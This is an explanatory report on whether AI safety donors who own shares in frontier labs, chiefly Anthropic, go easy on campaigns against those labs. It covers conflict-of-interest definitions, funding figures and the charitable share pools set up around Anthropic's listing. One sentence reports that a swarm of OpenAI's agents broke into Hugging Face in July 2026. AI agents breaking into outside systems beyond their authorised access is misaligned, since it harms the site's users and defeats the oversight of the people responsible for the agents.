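# AI safety donors who own shares in frontier AI labs, and whether this softens campaigns against the labs

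## Conflicts of interest, and who pays for campaigns about AI

Charitable donors fund much of AI safety, the research, policy work and advocacy that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Several of the biggest donors were also early investors in frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some campaigners believe that donors with lab shares go easy on the labs, while some people in the AI industry believe that these donors pay for alarm about AI because it benefits their holdings. Anthropic's stock-market listing on 19 November 2026 raised the sums at stake.

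A group that wants to picket a lab's offices or sue the lab may ask for money from a donor who owns shares in it. If the campaign works, the lab may have to delay a product or accept a limit on what it can train, and the donor's shares may lose value. If the donor says no, the group cannot tell whether the shares influenced the decision, and quite possibly the donor cannot either.

According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, has publicly said that Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, does not fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests." Judging an accusation like this requires knowing who else might have funded the group, and a definition of conflict of interest that does not assume in advance whether the accusation is true.

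### Who pays for AI safety work

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna started the foundation Good Ventures in 2011 to give away his Facebook fortune. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, advises the foundation. Its staff look for projects, investigate them, and recommend grants to Good Ventures and a growing number of other donors. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes Coefficient supports, along with global health and farm animal welfare. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, put Coefficient's giving so far at $7 billion, most of it from Moskovitz and Tuna. The amount from other donors is growing. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, reported that Coefficient directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all causes, including over $200 million from donors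 other than Good Ventures.

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype, gives away much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant programme that began in 2019. Part-time evaluators study the applications and recommend how to divide the money. Twelve of them took part in 2025, and SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) gave the expected total as $34.92 million. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, sorted the recipients by subject and put AI's share of the funding at 86%.

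Coefficient Giving funds this work on a larger scale. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

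The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives the best overall picture. Manifund, a small grantmaking platform, keeps this running list for people seeking funding. The table shows the list's figures as of 1 November 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
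| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m |
| SFF | $35m | $64m |
| Seven smaller funders together | about $32m | about $138m |

On these numbers, Coefficient supplied about 72% of the money in 2025 and will supply about 54% in 2026. These percentages are rough because Manifund calls many of its entries best guesses, some money is counted twice when one funder gives through another, and several of the 2026 entries are targets. The $409 million also includes a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. Using Coefficient's own narrower figure of $351 million lowers its 2025 share only slightly, to about 69%.

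The fall from 72% to 54% overstates how much the field's funding is spreading out, for two reasons. The largest newcomer and second-biggest funder on the list, the OpenAI Foundation, is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Funders listed separately also share donors. In 2026 Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder of SFF's main round. Of the $63.13 million that the evaluators recommended, Manifund attributes $34.10 million to Tallinn and $29.03 million to Moskovitz. Both men also fund Lightcone Commons, a new fund that works in much the same way as SFF. A group that Coefficient turns down and that then applies to SFF is still asking, in part, for Moskovitz's money, though different evaluators will read its application and may judge it quite differently.

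Outside money also has not yet reduced Good Ventures' share of AI funding very much. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient expected Good Ventures to make about $1 billion in AI grants during 2026, with additional grants from dozens of other donors whom Coefficient advises. Good Ventures, one couple's foundation, would then provide roughly half of the total in Manifund's table.

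Coefficient Giving does not dispute the concentration. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), it described itself and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and asked others to correct its blind spots. It also said that Good Ventures sometimes declines opportunities Coefficient considers outstanding, such as certain conservative groups working on AI policy. A campaign group therefore has to persuade the grantmaker that its project is good and also find the donor willing to be associated with it. Because a group's conservatism is unrelated to lab shares, the example also shows that donors can have other reasons for declining a good project.

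The Effective Altruism Forum post *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* calls a single dominant funder a single point of failure, in light of the collapse of the FTX Foundation. A dominant funder can also limit campaigns without collapsing. When one foundation supplies half or more of the money, its reasons for avoiding a campaign, good or bad, determine what the field does. If ten donors of equal size each had some private reason to avoid funding pickets of a lab, the reasons would probably differ, and a determined group could find a donor whose reasons did not rule out its campaign.

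### What counts as an adversarial campaign

An adversarial campaign puts unwelcome pressure on a lab through organised protest, litigation, hostile publicity, or lobbying for limits that the lab opposes. In June 2025 members of PauseAI demonstrated outside Google DeepMind's London office and accused the company of breaking its promises on safety reporting. That month two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files*, a collection of documents and complaints about how OpenAI's leaders had run the company. In August the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in a California court.

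Most of what AI safety donors pay for is work other than campaigns. Labs also pay for a good deal of safety research, sometimes alongside the donors. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the donor Jaan Tallinn among the backers of a research fund of over $10 million. Evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, usually depend on the lab for access. People who do cooperative policy work look for rules that the labs can accept. Others use private persuasion, as when an investor tells a chief executive that a release looks reckless.

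The line between evaluation and hostile publicity is the hardest to draw, because an evaluator can do a lab more damage than a picket can. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to examine the break-in. One of them, as Smith noted, was Redwood Research, which had received $36 million from Coefficient the previous November. The episode embarrassed OpenAI, but the examination was not an adversarial campaign, because OpenAI had asked for it. Pressure on a lab is adversarial only if the lab has not consented to it, however harsh the findings are.

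Whether a campaign is adversarial depends on the lab. Transformer reported that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs political candidates who favour AI safety regulation. Lobbying for such regulation is hardly hostile to Anthropic where the company supports the measure, but a rival that opposes it will see the lobbying as hostile. A donor with shares in one lab may have no financial reason to avoid a fight with another, and could even gain from it.

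A donor could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on safety research, evaluation and cooperative policy without ever funding anything a lab would object to. Spending on that scale is good evidence that a donor cares about safety, but it shows very little about whether the donor avoids fights with the labs. Pointing to the size of the grants, a common defence against the charge of softness, therefore does not answer it.

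### What a conflict of interest is

The most useful definition here comes from medicine, where doctors and researchers take money from the companies whose drugs they prescribe and test. In *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993), the political theorist Dennis Thompson defined a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one. A committee of the US Institute of Medicine built on his work in 2009. Its definition, in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, is "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement or actions regarding a primary one.

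The primary interest is whatever the role exists to serve, such as a patient's welfare or the soundness of a study. Secondary interests, which are mostly legitimate, include money, promotion, recognition, and favours to friends and family. A secondary interest has "undue influence" when it gets more weight in a decision than it should and distorts the pursuit of the primary interest. Conflict-of-interest rules concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and regulate than the other interests. The committee did not claim that money corrupts people more than the other interests do.

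An AI safety donor's primary interest is their declared purpose, which is to reduce the risks from AI as far as the money allows. The value of their lab shares is a secondary interest. The donor has a conflict of interest when a grant could lower that value.

That conclusion is about the donor's situation. A decision is biased only if the shares led the donor to decide differently. The National Academies committee said that a conflict exists whether or not the person gives in to it, and that finding one is "a judgment about the situation and not about the professional". Critics confuse conflict with bias when they call a donor corrupt for owning shares, and donors do the same when they cite their clean record as proof that they have no conflict.

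The committee had practical reasons for keeping them apart. Outsiders can seldom work out why someone made a decision, and a serious attempt to find out would be intrusive and slow. The person may not know either, since people can be influenced without being aware of it. And many professional decisions are close calls, with respectable reasons on each side. Grantmaking consists largely of close calls. Coefficient Giving wrote in September 2026 that it expected to keep saying no to many proposals, even good ones. When it refuses a protest group, that is one refusal among many, and it can nearly always give a plausible reason.

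The law professor Marc Rodwin objects to so wide a definition in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine*, a 2018 article. He argues that in law, a person has a conflict of interest only if they have a duty to serve some party or perform some role, and incentives or divided loyalties that encourage them to breach it. On this view, a billionaire who gives away her own money may not have a conflict, because it is not obvious to whom she owes a duty. If the money is in a foundation, however, the law does regulate the conflicts of the people who run it. A grantmaker's employees also have a defined role, so Rodwin's test fits the people around a donor better than it fits the donor.

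A critic who says that Moskovitz or Tallinn "has a conflict of interest" is using the term more broadly than lawyers would. The broader use seems reasonable here, because campaigners fear that private holdings shape what a whole field is able to do, and this could happen without anyone breaching a legal duty.

Conflicts also vary in severity, which the National Academies committee judged by how likely undue influence was and how much harm it would cause. Undue influence is more likely when the secondary interest is more valuable, the relationship is longer and closer, and the decision-maker has more freedom to act. The harm depends on how important the primary interest is, how many people the decision affects, and whether anyone can hold the decision-maker to account.

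Big AI safety donors score high on several of these counts, even leaving aside the size of their shareholdings. They have almost complete freedom over what they fund. At Coefficient, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Their decisions affect the whole field, as the funding figures show. They also face little accountability, since a foundation reports the grants it makes but has no duty to report the ones it refuses. It is less clear how they score on the value of their shares, because the committee measured a financial interest against the income or budget of the people concerned, and a stake that would be very large relative to a hospital doctor's income may be a small part of a billionaire's fortune.

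### One donor, one change at a time

Suppose Ruth gives $20 million a year to AI safety, and a group asks her for $500,000 to picket a lab and prepare a lawsuit against it. To begin with, she owns no shares in the lab and knows nobody there. She thinks its strategy is reckless, and she does not care what the newspapers write about her. She has no conflict of interest, so she only has to decide whether pickets and lawsuits do any good.

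A donor who owns $200 million worth of a lab's shares has a conflict of interest even before she opens a group's application for money to picket that lab. If she pays for the picket, she has acted well despite the conflict, but she still has it. If she refuses, the shares may have swayed her, or the group may have sent her a bad plan.

Take the shares away again and change her opinion of the lab instead. Ruth has come to think that it is more careful than its rivals, and that slowing it down would hand the lead to someone worse. She refuses. She may be badly mistaken, but sincere agreement with a lab's strategy is not a conflict of interest. Rodwin warns against counting it as one, because every possible source of bias would then qualify and the term would stop picking anything out. (If Ruth had both the shares and the opinion, it would be much harder to say which had produced the other.)

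Suppose next that Ruth has her old opinion back and that the lab's chief executive is her oldest friend. The Institute of Medicine's committee counted favours to friends among the secondary interests, and Rodwin's legal definition covers divided loyalties, so friendship can also create a conflict of interest. The conflict is not financial, because Ruth could not sell the friendship, and a register of shareholdings would not show it.

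Last, suppose the donor has no such friend but fears bad publicity, such as a protest that turns ugly and a headline with her name in it. If she is worried only about her own reputation, this too is a secondary interest, though one she would have even if she owned no shares. If she is worried that the headline would discredit the researchers and policy groups she supports, she is weighing one part of her primary interest against another, as a donor should. The company that runs SFF's grant rounds has given a reason of this second kind. According to Manifund, the company does not want to recommend funding for work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen public AI discourse". A donor could hold that view with or without a stake in a lab.

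Ruth could turn the group down with the same two-line email for any of these reasons. Selling her shares would remove only the financial one.

Real donors usually differ from Ruth's starting point in more than one respect. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's co-founder Daniela Amodei and now works at the company, so the largest funder's ties to Anthropic include family and a shared outlook as well as money. Cases in which these factors occur separately are more revealing. Tallinn, for example, was an early investor in labs, and his funding priorities, as Manifund lists them, include speed limits on AI, liability laws and off-switches.

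## Early investors who became leading donors

Anthropic first took money from outside investors in May 2021. Jaan Tallinn led the round and Dustin Moskovitz joined it. Both men were already funding AI safety work, and the company had no product yet. When Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq five and a half years later, investors valued it at more than a trillion dollars, and the press estimated that each man's original stake was worth billions.

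Private companies in the United States generally do not have to publish a list of their shareholders, but Anthropic has named some of its early investors, without saying how much each paid. It listed five participants in its first round, a $124 million Series A, and said there were others. In 2022 it listed investors in its $580 million Series B. The table shows both lists with the latest estimates of each investor's stake.

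| Investor | Series A, 2021 | Series B, 2022 | Stake in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | led the round | yes | about 1.15% (estimate) |
| Dustin Moskovitz | yes | not listed | up to 0.8%, moved to a nonprofit (estimate) |
| Center for Emerging Risk Research | yes | yes | no figure |
| James McClave | yes | yes | no figure |
| Eric Schmidt | yes | not listed | no figure |
| Sam Bankman-Fried and FTX | not listed | led the round | none, sold in 2024 |

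The names are reliable because the company itself stated them. Both percentages are Forbes estimates that other outlets have repeated, and neither holder has confirmed them.

Venture capital firms, the usual buyers of shares in young technology companies, are missing from these lists. Newcomer's *The Story of Anthropic's Cap Table* explains that such firms declined to invest in Anthropic for years because they feared its unusual structure and fixation on safety made it a bad investment. Even in the month before the listing, no venture firm owned more than 2% of the company. Their reluctance let a few people who cared about AI risk buy shares early and cheaply, and end up with holdings as large as professional investors'.

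### Jaan Tallinn

The first frontier lab Tallinn backed was DeepMind, founded in London in 2010. According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, which draws on a 2023 interview with him, he was an early financial supporter and sat on its board. Google bought the company in 2014, so he no longer owns shares in DeepMind itself. He also offered to pay for safety research at OpenAI and met its staff regularly, but in the end put no money into it.

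Tallinn met Dario Amodei there. When he heard that Amodei was leaving to start his own company, Tallinn contacted him immediately, and he later led Anthropic's Series A. A lead investor often takes a board seat, but Tallinn told Semafor that he preferred to have someone he trusted there. He said he had argued for Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, who became a director. Tallinn did not mention being a board observer, who can attend meetings but not vote.

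Tallinn's investment gave him access to Anthropic's leaders but little control over them. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. Anthropic did not sign. Jack Clark, one of its founders, said the company had a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn told Semafor he was disappointed.

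#### What he paid, and what he owns

Some press accounts greatly overstate what Tallinn paid. Rzeczpospolita's *Estoński miliarder przewidział potęgę Anthropic. Teraz może zostać jednym z największych wygranych*, for example, attributes the entire $124 million first round to him. CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo* gives a better figure, citing Forbes, of about $60 million across the two rounds, invested through his company Metaplanet. Even if he had put all of that into the first round, it would have been less than half the total raised.

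Sources also disagree about Anthropic's valuation in the Series A. The Estonian business daily Äripäev gives $623 million in *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025). PitchBook, a private-investment data company, gives about $461 million, according to NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity*. The new money, which some valuations include and others leave out, doesn't fully explain the gap, because adding $124 million to PitchBook's figure gives only $585 million. On either valuation, Tallinn bought his shares for a tiny fraction of their present price.

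Tallinn now owns a much smaller fraction of Anthropic than he did after those rounds. When a company issues shares to new investors, existing holders are diluted, meaning they keep the same number of shares but own a smaller part of the company. Tallinn told Äripäev in September 2025 that several rounds since the Series A had substantially diluted Metaplanet's holding, but he did not say how much was left. Forbes's figure of 1.15% is the most specific estimate available, and Ámbito's *De alertar sobre los peligros de la IA a amasar una fortuna* dates it to the last private funding round, in May 2026.

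Tallinn's stake of a little over 1% makes him one of Anthropic's largest individual shareholders. Forbes valued it at $15.6 billion at the offering price of $83 a share, which implies about 188 million shares. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each of the seven co-founders owned about 240 million shares before the listing. If Forbes is right, Tallinn has more than three-quarters as many shares as any one founder. The founders' reported stakes of 3.6% or 3.7% are percentages of one class of shares, not of the whole company, so they are not directly comparable with his. His holding is about as large as those of the venture firms Menlo Ventures and ICONIQ Capital, which Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* put at more than $14 billion and about $17 billion.

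The value of Tallinn's stake has swung widely. It was worth $11.1 billion at the $965 billion valuation of May 2026. When trading opened on 19 November at $111.50 a share, it was worth about $21 billion, and at that day's close of $97.17 it was worth about $18 billion. Five days later Ámbito reported that the shares were trading below the offering price of $83, so the stake had lost more than $5 billion on paper since trading opened. That loss is roughly a hundred times what SFF expected to distribute in all of 2025.

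The stake is nearly all of Tallinn's wealth, which matters more for judging his conflict of interest. ERR News' *Jaan Tallinn tops Äripäev rich list with €10.3bn net worth* (2026) reported Äripäev's estimate that Anthropic shares made up nearly €9.8 billion of his €10.3 billion, or about 95%. Ámbito gives estimates for the first day of trading of $21 billion out of $22.4 billion, or 94%.

Both sets of numbers are somewhat uncertain. Äripäev's 2024 list put Tallinn's entire fortune at €474 million, and one of its journalists, Ken Rohelaan, admitted being surprised by a figure above €10 billion. On the day of the listing, Äripäev's *Anthropicu IPO kasvatas Jaan Tallinna vara üle 15 miljardi* (2026) raised its estimate of Tallinn's total wealth to €15.5 billion and noted that estimates of his Anthropic stake differed by billions of euros. Even if Äripäev had overstated that stake by a factor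 of five, it would still make up most of his wealth.

#### Whether he has sold

Nobody outside Tallinn's circle seems to know whether he has sold any of his shares. Mint's *Who is Jaan Tallinn*, which follows a CNBC report, lists earlier sales as one of the unknowns that would affect his gains, and according to Rzeczpospolita he declined to comment. Asked online before the listing whether he had taken any profits from Anthropic yet, he answered that illiquidity, the difficulty of turning private shares into cash, was a big constraint on his giving. That suggests he had not sold much by then.

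The terms of the offering provide firmer evidence about the listing itself. The company offered new shares, and existing shareholders offered another 23.6 million, according to Asianet Newsable, which said those shareholders' identities were undisclosed. But Financial Express reported from the prospectus, the document that describes a share offering to investors, that each of the seven founders was selling 3,378,378 shares, or about 23.6 million in total. That accounts for all the existing shares on sale, so on those terms neither Tallinn nor Moskovitz's nonprofit sold anything in the offering.

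Tallinn also could not have ended his conflict of interest by selling his shares for at least some months after the listing. Early shareholders usually agree to a lock-up, a period after a listing in which they may not sell. CzechCrunch reported that his shares were under one, and Ámbito reported that the restrictions lasted up to a year for certain holders with more than 0.5% of the company. His 1.15% stake would put him over that threshold.

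### Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna

Moskovitz and his wife fund far more AI safety work than Tallinn does, but less is public about their Anthropic shares. Anthropic named Moskovitz personally as an investor in its 2021 announcement but did not publish what he paid. NDTV Profit reported that he had invested through Open Philanthropy, which would make the grantmaker itself a shareholder. Anthropic's announcement is better evidence, because the company knew who was buying and published the list at the time.

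In early 2025 the couple moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle that Forbes did not name, according to *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, an article on the cryptocurrency news site Protos that relays Forbes's reporting. Forbes valued the stake at $500 million by November 2025. It later estimated that the donated stake was at most 0.8% of Anthropic, which would have been worth over $7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation.

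These two estimates are hard to reconcile. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025. At that valuation, a $500 million holding would be about 0.27% of the company, a third of the later maximum. If 0.27% was right, the holding would have been worth about $2.6 billion in May 2026, and somewhat less after dilution. Forbes may have learned more between the two estimates, or it may have given 0.8% only as a ceiling. Either way, the $7 billion figure for Moskovitz's holding is best treated as the top of a wide range.

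Protos quotes Moskovitz confirming the holding: "Our Anthropic shares are entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit." If this is accurate, a fall in Anthropic's share price would cost him nothing personally, though it would leave the foundation with less to give away. The statement does not reveal how many shares the foundation holds or whether it has sold any since.

It is also unclear which foundation he meant. Good Ventures is the obvious candidate. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, wrote that the shares did not literally go to Coefficient, which fits its role as an adviser. Protos found $10.1 billion in assets in the latest tax filing available for Good Ventures. The filing names hundreds of publicly traded shares but groups private investments into general categories, and Anthropic does not appear.

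That absence proves very little, because Anthropic was still a private company and a holding in it would have belonged in one of the general categories. American foundations can also take until the following November to file for a calendar year, so the latest filing available in September 2026 probably covered 2024, before the transfer. A filing for 2025 could show a jump in private investments, though the foundation would not have to name the company.

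A stake of $2.6 billion would equal about a quarter of the $10.1 billion in assets, and one of over $7 billion would equal more than two-thirds. Even the lower figure exceeds the roughly $1 billion that Good Ventures expected to spend on AI grants in 2026. These comparisons only work if the shares are in Good Ventures or a vehicle that serves the same purpose, which Moskovitz's phrase "our foundation" makes likely. Unlike Tallinn, the couple also have a large fortune from another source, Facebook, so their giving could continue if Anthropic's shares became worthless.

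### The other early investors

The Center for Emerging Risk Research, another investor on Anthropic's lists, also makes grants. It bought shares in both rounds and later became Polaris Ventures, according to the EA Forum's entry on Anthropic. It is now called Macroscopic Ventures and appears as "Macroscopic" on Manifund's list of AI safety funders.

The donors behind Coefficient, SFF and Macroscopic, three of the largest funders on that list, all bought shares in Anthropic's first funding round. Tallinn and Moskovitz bought theirs as individuals and gave money away through other organisations, whereas Macroscopic bought the shares and makes the grants itself. Anthropic published neither the price nor the number of shares, so outsiders can't compare Macroscopic's stake with its grants.

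Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, invested in Anthropic's Series A but is not on the list of Series B investors. In November 2026, Asianet Newsable still listed him as an Anthropic investor but gave no figure for his stake. He made his fortune at Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, now owns Google DeepMind and a large part of Anthropic. If he has kept much of his Alphabet stock, it may give him a larger interest in a frontier lab than his direct holding in Anthropic does.

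James McClave invested in both rounds. Anthropic's announcements gave only his name, as James in the first and Jim in the second, and press coverage of the listing has focused on better-known investors. His case shows how little outsiders can learn about a wealthy early shareholder when no newspaper has tried to estimate his wealth.

#### FTX

Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, supplied most of the money in Anthropic's Series B. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) puts its investment at $500 million of the $580 million raised. Two of his close colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, also appear among the investors. FTX's investment was the largest in Anthropic's early history, but its shares carried no votes and so gave it no formal say in how the company was run.

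At the time, Bankman-Fried was also becoming one of the largest donors to AI safety, through the FTX Foundation. For a few months in 2022 he was both an investor and a donor, like Tallinn and Moskovitz, but on a bigger scale. FTX collapsed that November, and the people managing its bankruptcy took control of the shares.

FTX's bankruptcy managers sold the stake in two parts for a total of roughly $1.3 billion. In March 2024 they agreed to sell about two-thirds of the shares for $884 million, which Mathews and Goldman reported as the price of the whole stake. They sold the rest a few months later for about $450 million. The proceeds went towards repaying FTX's customers, and none reached AI safety groups. No donor to the field has an interest in those shares today.

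The sale also removed what could have been the largest conflict of interest. FTX had invested about eight times as much as Tallinn did over both rounds, although it paid a higher price per share than he had paid in the first. If FTX had survived and kept its stake, its founder would probably have become by far the field's richest donor, with most of his new wealth in one lab.

### What the listing documents reveal

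On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock-market regulator, as companies must before selling shares to the public in the United States. The filing is the most authoritative document about Anthropic's ownership, since a false statement in it can lead to lawsuits and penalties. Readers might expect it to show how much Tallinn and Moskovitz own.

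The rules for a share offering require a company to name only its directors and top executives, anyone with more than 5% of a class of voting shares, and anyone selling in the offering. Asianet Newsable found that Amazon and Alphabet were the only significant outside shareholders Anthropic disclosed. They would own about 14.7% and 13.7% after the offering. Investors below 5% who were not selling went unnamed. Forbes's estimates put Tallinn's stake and that of Moskovitz's nonprofit well below 5%, and the other 2021 investors are presumably below it too.

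The cut-off makes sense as a way to tell buyers who might control the company, and the early donors have little such control. According to the registration statement, a company that the seven founders own together holds 50.1% of the votes on most questions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose trustees Anthropic describes as financially disinterested, can elect a majority of the directors. Each founder's own shares carry only about 1.6% of the votes, and Tallinn's would carry a little over 1% if they are ordinary voting shares.

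A conflict of interest, however, depends on how much money the donor has at stake, which can be enough to influence them even if their holding is far too small to influence Anthropic. The 5% disclosure threshold in securities law can miss such holdings, since someone could own tens of billions of dollars' worth of shares in a company worth $1.4 trillion and still fall below it.

The prospectus contains one link to the donors. Financial Express reported that the entry for Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chair of its board, includes stock options and restricted stock units (shares promised to an employee and delivered over time) that belong to her husband, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky helped build the field's largest grantmaker. The prospectus gives no figure for the holdings of the couple whose money that grantmaker directs.

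### Ties that are not shares

Karnofsky's connection with frontier labs began in 2017, when Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI and he joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. OpenAI was then purely a nonprofit, so the grant brought no shares. It did bring influence, as Open Philanthropy openly said at the time. Karnofsky left the board in 2021.

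He was already close to people inside the company. According to Mathews and Goldman, he had once been Dario Amodei's roommate, and he and Daniela Amodei lived with Dario during their engagement. Both siblings worked at OpenAI before leaving in late 2020 to found Anthropic. During those years he led a grantmaker while helping to oversee a lab that it funded and that employed members of his family.

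After 2021 the family tie also became financial. Daniela Amodei had a founder's share of Anthropic, and her husband was still a senior figure at Open Philanthropy, which he left in April 2024 for a think tank. The holding she kept after the listing, including his options and stock units, was worth nearly $20 billion at the offering price. It was worth far less while he worked at Open Philanthropy, and much of its later growth would have been hard to foresee. Still, for about three years one of the most influential people in AI safety funding belonged to a household that owned a large part of a frontier lab.

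Open Philanthropy also had an employee, Muehlhauser, on Anthropic's board. He was Tallinn's preferred candidate and kept his job at the grantmaker while he served. He left the board in 2024, when Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors* announced a new director, and gave his work at Open Philanthropy as the reason. He still helps shape Coefficient's spending on AI.

Muehlhauser's conflict is legally the clearest of these, because it meets even Rodwin's narrower definition. While he was on Anthropic's board, he owed the company a director's duty of loyalty, and he also had to judge which AI projects deserved a donor's money. An application to fund a campaign against Anthropic would have put those two duties in conflict. His conflict ended when he stepped down, whereas a shareholder's lasts as long as they keep the shares.

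Karnofsky moved in the other direction, joining Anthropic in January 2025. The company did not announce the hiring, which Mathews and Goldman revealed the following month. A spokesperson told them he reported to co-founder Jared Kaplan and worked on safety planning and the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the dangers of more powerful models. Those rules are an obvious target for campaigns against the company, since critics can accuse it of weakening or breaking them.

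He no longer has a formal role in Coefficient's grants, so his marriage and his shares do not give its current staff a financial conflict of interest. Any remaining influence is personal. If staff fund a campaign against Anthropic's safety policy, they are funding an attack on work that Coefficient's co-founder helped write.

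## Lab shares already promised to charity

Anthropic's founders and staff have promised to charity a large part of the shares they earned by building the company, and Anthropic has also set aside shares for public causes. Together these commitments are much larger than the stakes of the early investors Tallinn and Moskovitz, who bought their shares with money they had made elsewhere. The value of the promised shares depends on how well Anthropic does.

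Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, a record according to the Associated Press. The shares rose sharply on the first day but were trading below the offering price five days later.

The table gives rough sizes for the charitable pools at the offering price.

| Pool | Shares | Value at $83 | Who picks the recipients | What could stop the gift |
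|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | about 1.36bn | $113bn | each founder | the founder changes their mind |
| Public Benefit Fund | about 850m | $71bn | Anthropic | Anthropic keeps the shares |
| Company matching | over 550m | $46bn | the employee | the employee does not give |
| Employee pledges | about 240m | $20bn | the employee | the employee does not give |

The founders' figure is 80% of the 1.70 billion shares they held on 30 September, according to Financial Express. The figures for the fund and the matching programme come from UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which summarises a TechCrunch article. The employee figure of roughly 240 million shares is the least reliable. It comes from dividing TechCrunch's estimate of those pledges, about $23 billion, by the share price of about $95 that TechCrunch used for the fund.

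The four pools total about 3 billion shares, worth about $250 billion at the offering price, or around 25 times the assets Good Ventures reported in its latest available tax filing. If the fund's 850 million shares are 5% of Anthropic, the company has about 17 billion shares and the pools make up nearly 18% of it. Anthropic's own figure was roughly 20%, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new ‘public benefit’ fund* (2026). The total may count some shares twice, since founders could have pledged part of their holdings through the matching programme.

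This money is not reserved for AI safety. TechCrunch's interviews suggested that much of the employees' share would go to AI safety research and to groups connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the causes where donations do the most good. Those groups also work on malaria, extreme poverty and farm animals. If only 5% of the $250 billion reached AI safety, the field would receive $12.5 billion, several times what it expected to receive in 2026.

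### Employee pledges and the company match

Anthropic's employees can pledge shares to charities of their choice. The company adds three shares for each one that longer-serving employees donate, and one for each one that newer employees donate. About half of the staff took part, according to the Associated Press.

Suppose an engineer who joined early owns 10,000 shares and gives 4,000 of them to a charity. Her gift is worth $332,000 at the offering price. Anthropic adds 12,000 shares, so the charity receives 16,000, worth about $1.33 million. If a newer colleague makes the same gift, Anthropic adds only 4,000 shares, so the charity receives 8,000, worth $664,000.

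Anthropic makes its matching donations in Class N shares, which have the same economic rights as its ordinary shares but almost no votes. They generally convert to ordinary voting shares when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer. A charity can therefore get full value for its matching shares, but it cannot use them to vote against Anthropic's management.

Other shareholders bear the cost because new shares dilute their stakes. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the accounts Anthropic showed to prospective investors included a non-cash expense for its charitable commitments.

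Anthropic reserved 550 million shares to cover pledges made before 30 September 2026. TechCrunch estimated that the company could contribute about $53 billion against $23 billion from employees, an average match of 2.3 to 1. If both estimates are right, about two-thirds of the pledged shares qualify for the three-to-one rate, so most of this money will be directed by early employees, who have also worked longest with the founders.

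Some employees will give through donor-advised funds. The engineer could put her 4,000 shares into such a fund, take the tax deduction at once, and choose the charities years later. She cannot take the shares back after the transfer. The organisation that runs the fund legally owns them, but such organisations nearly always follow the donor's recommendations. UA.News warned that this route may limit the early effect of the donations. Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, a donor-advised fund provider that works with Anthropic, told the Associated Press that he expected this younger generation of donors to give faster than earlier ones.

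KSL reported that many employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. They have had some chances to raise cash, including a February 2026 offer that, according to Transformer, let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares. The company's matching shares depend on the employees' own gifts, so if an employee drops a pledge, the charity loses both.

### The founders' pledges

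Each of Anthropic's seven founders has publicly promised to give away 80% of their wealth. At the offering price, these pledges were worth about $112 billion in total, according to KSL, close to the $113 billion in the table. Anthropic describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, so a founder could legally give nothing.

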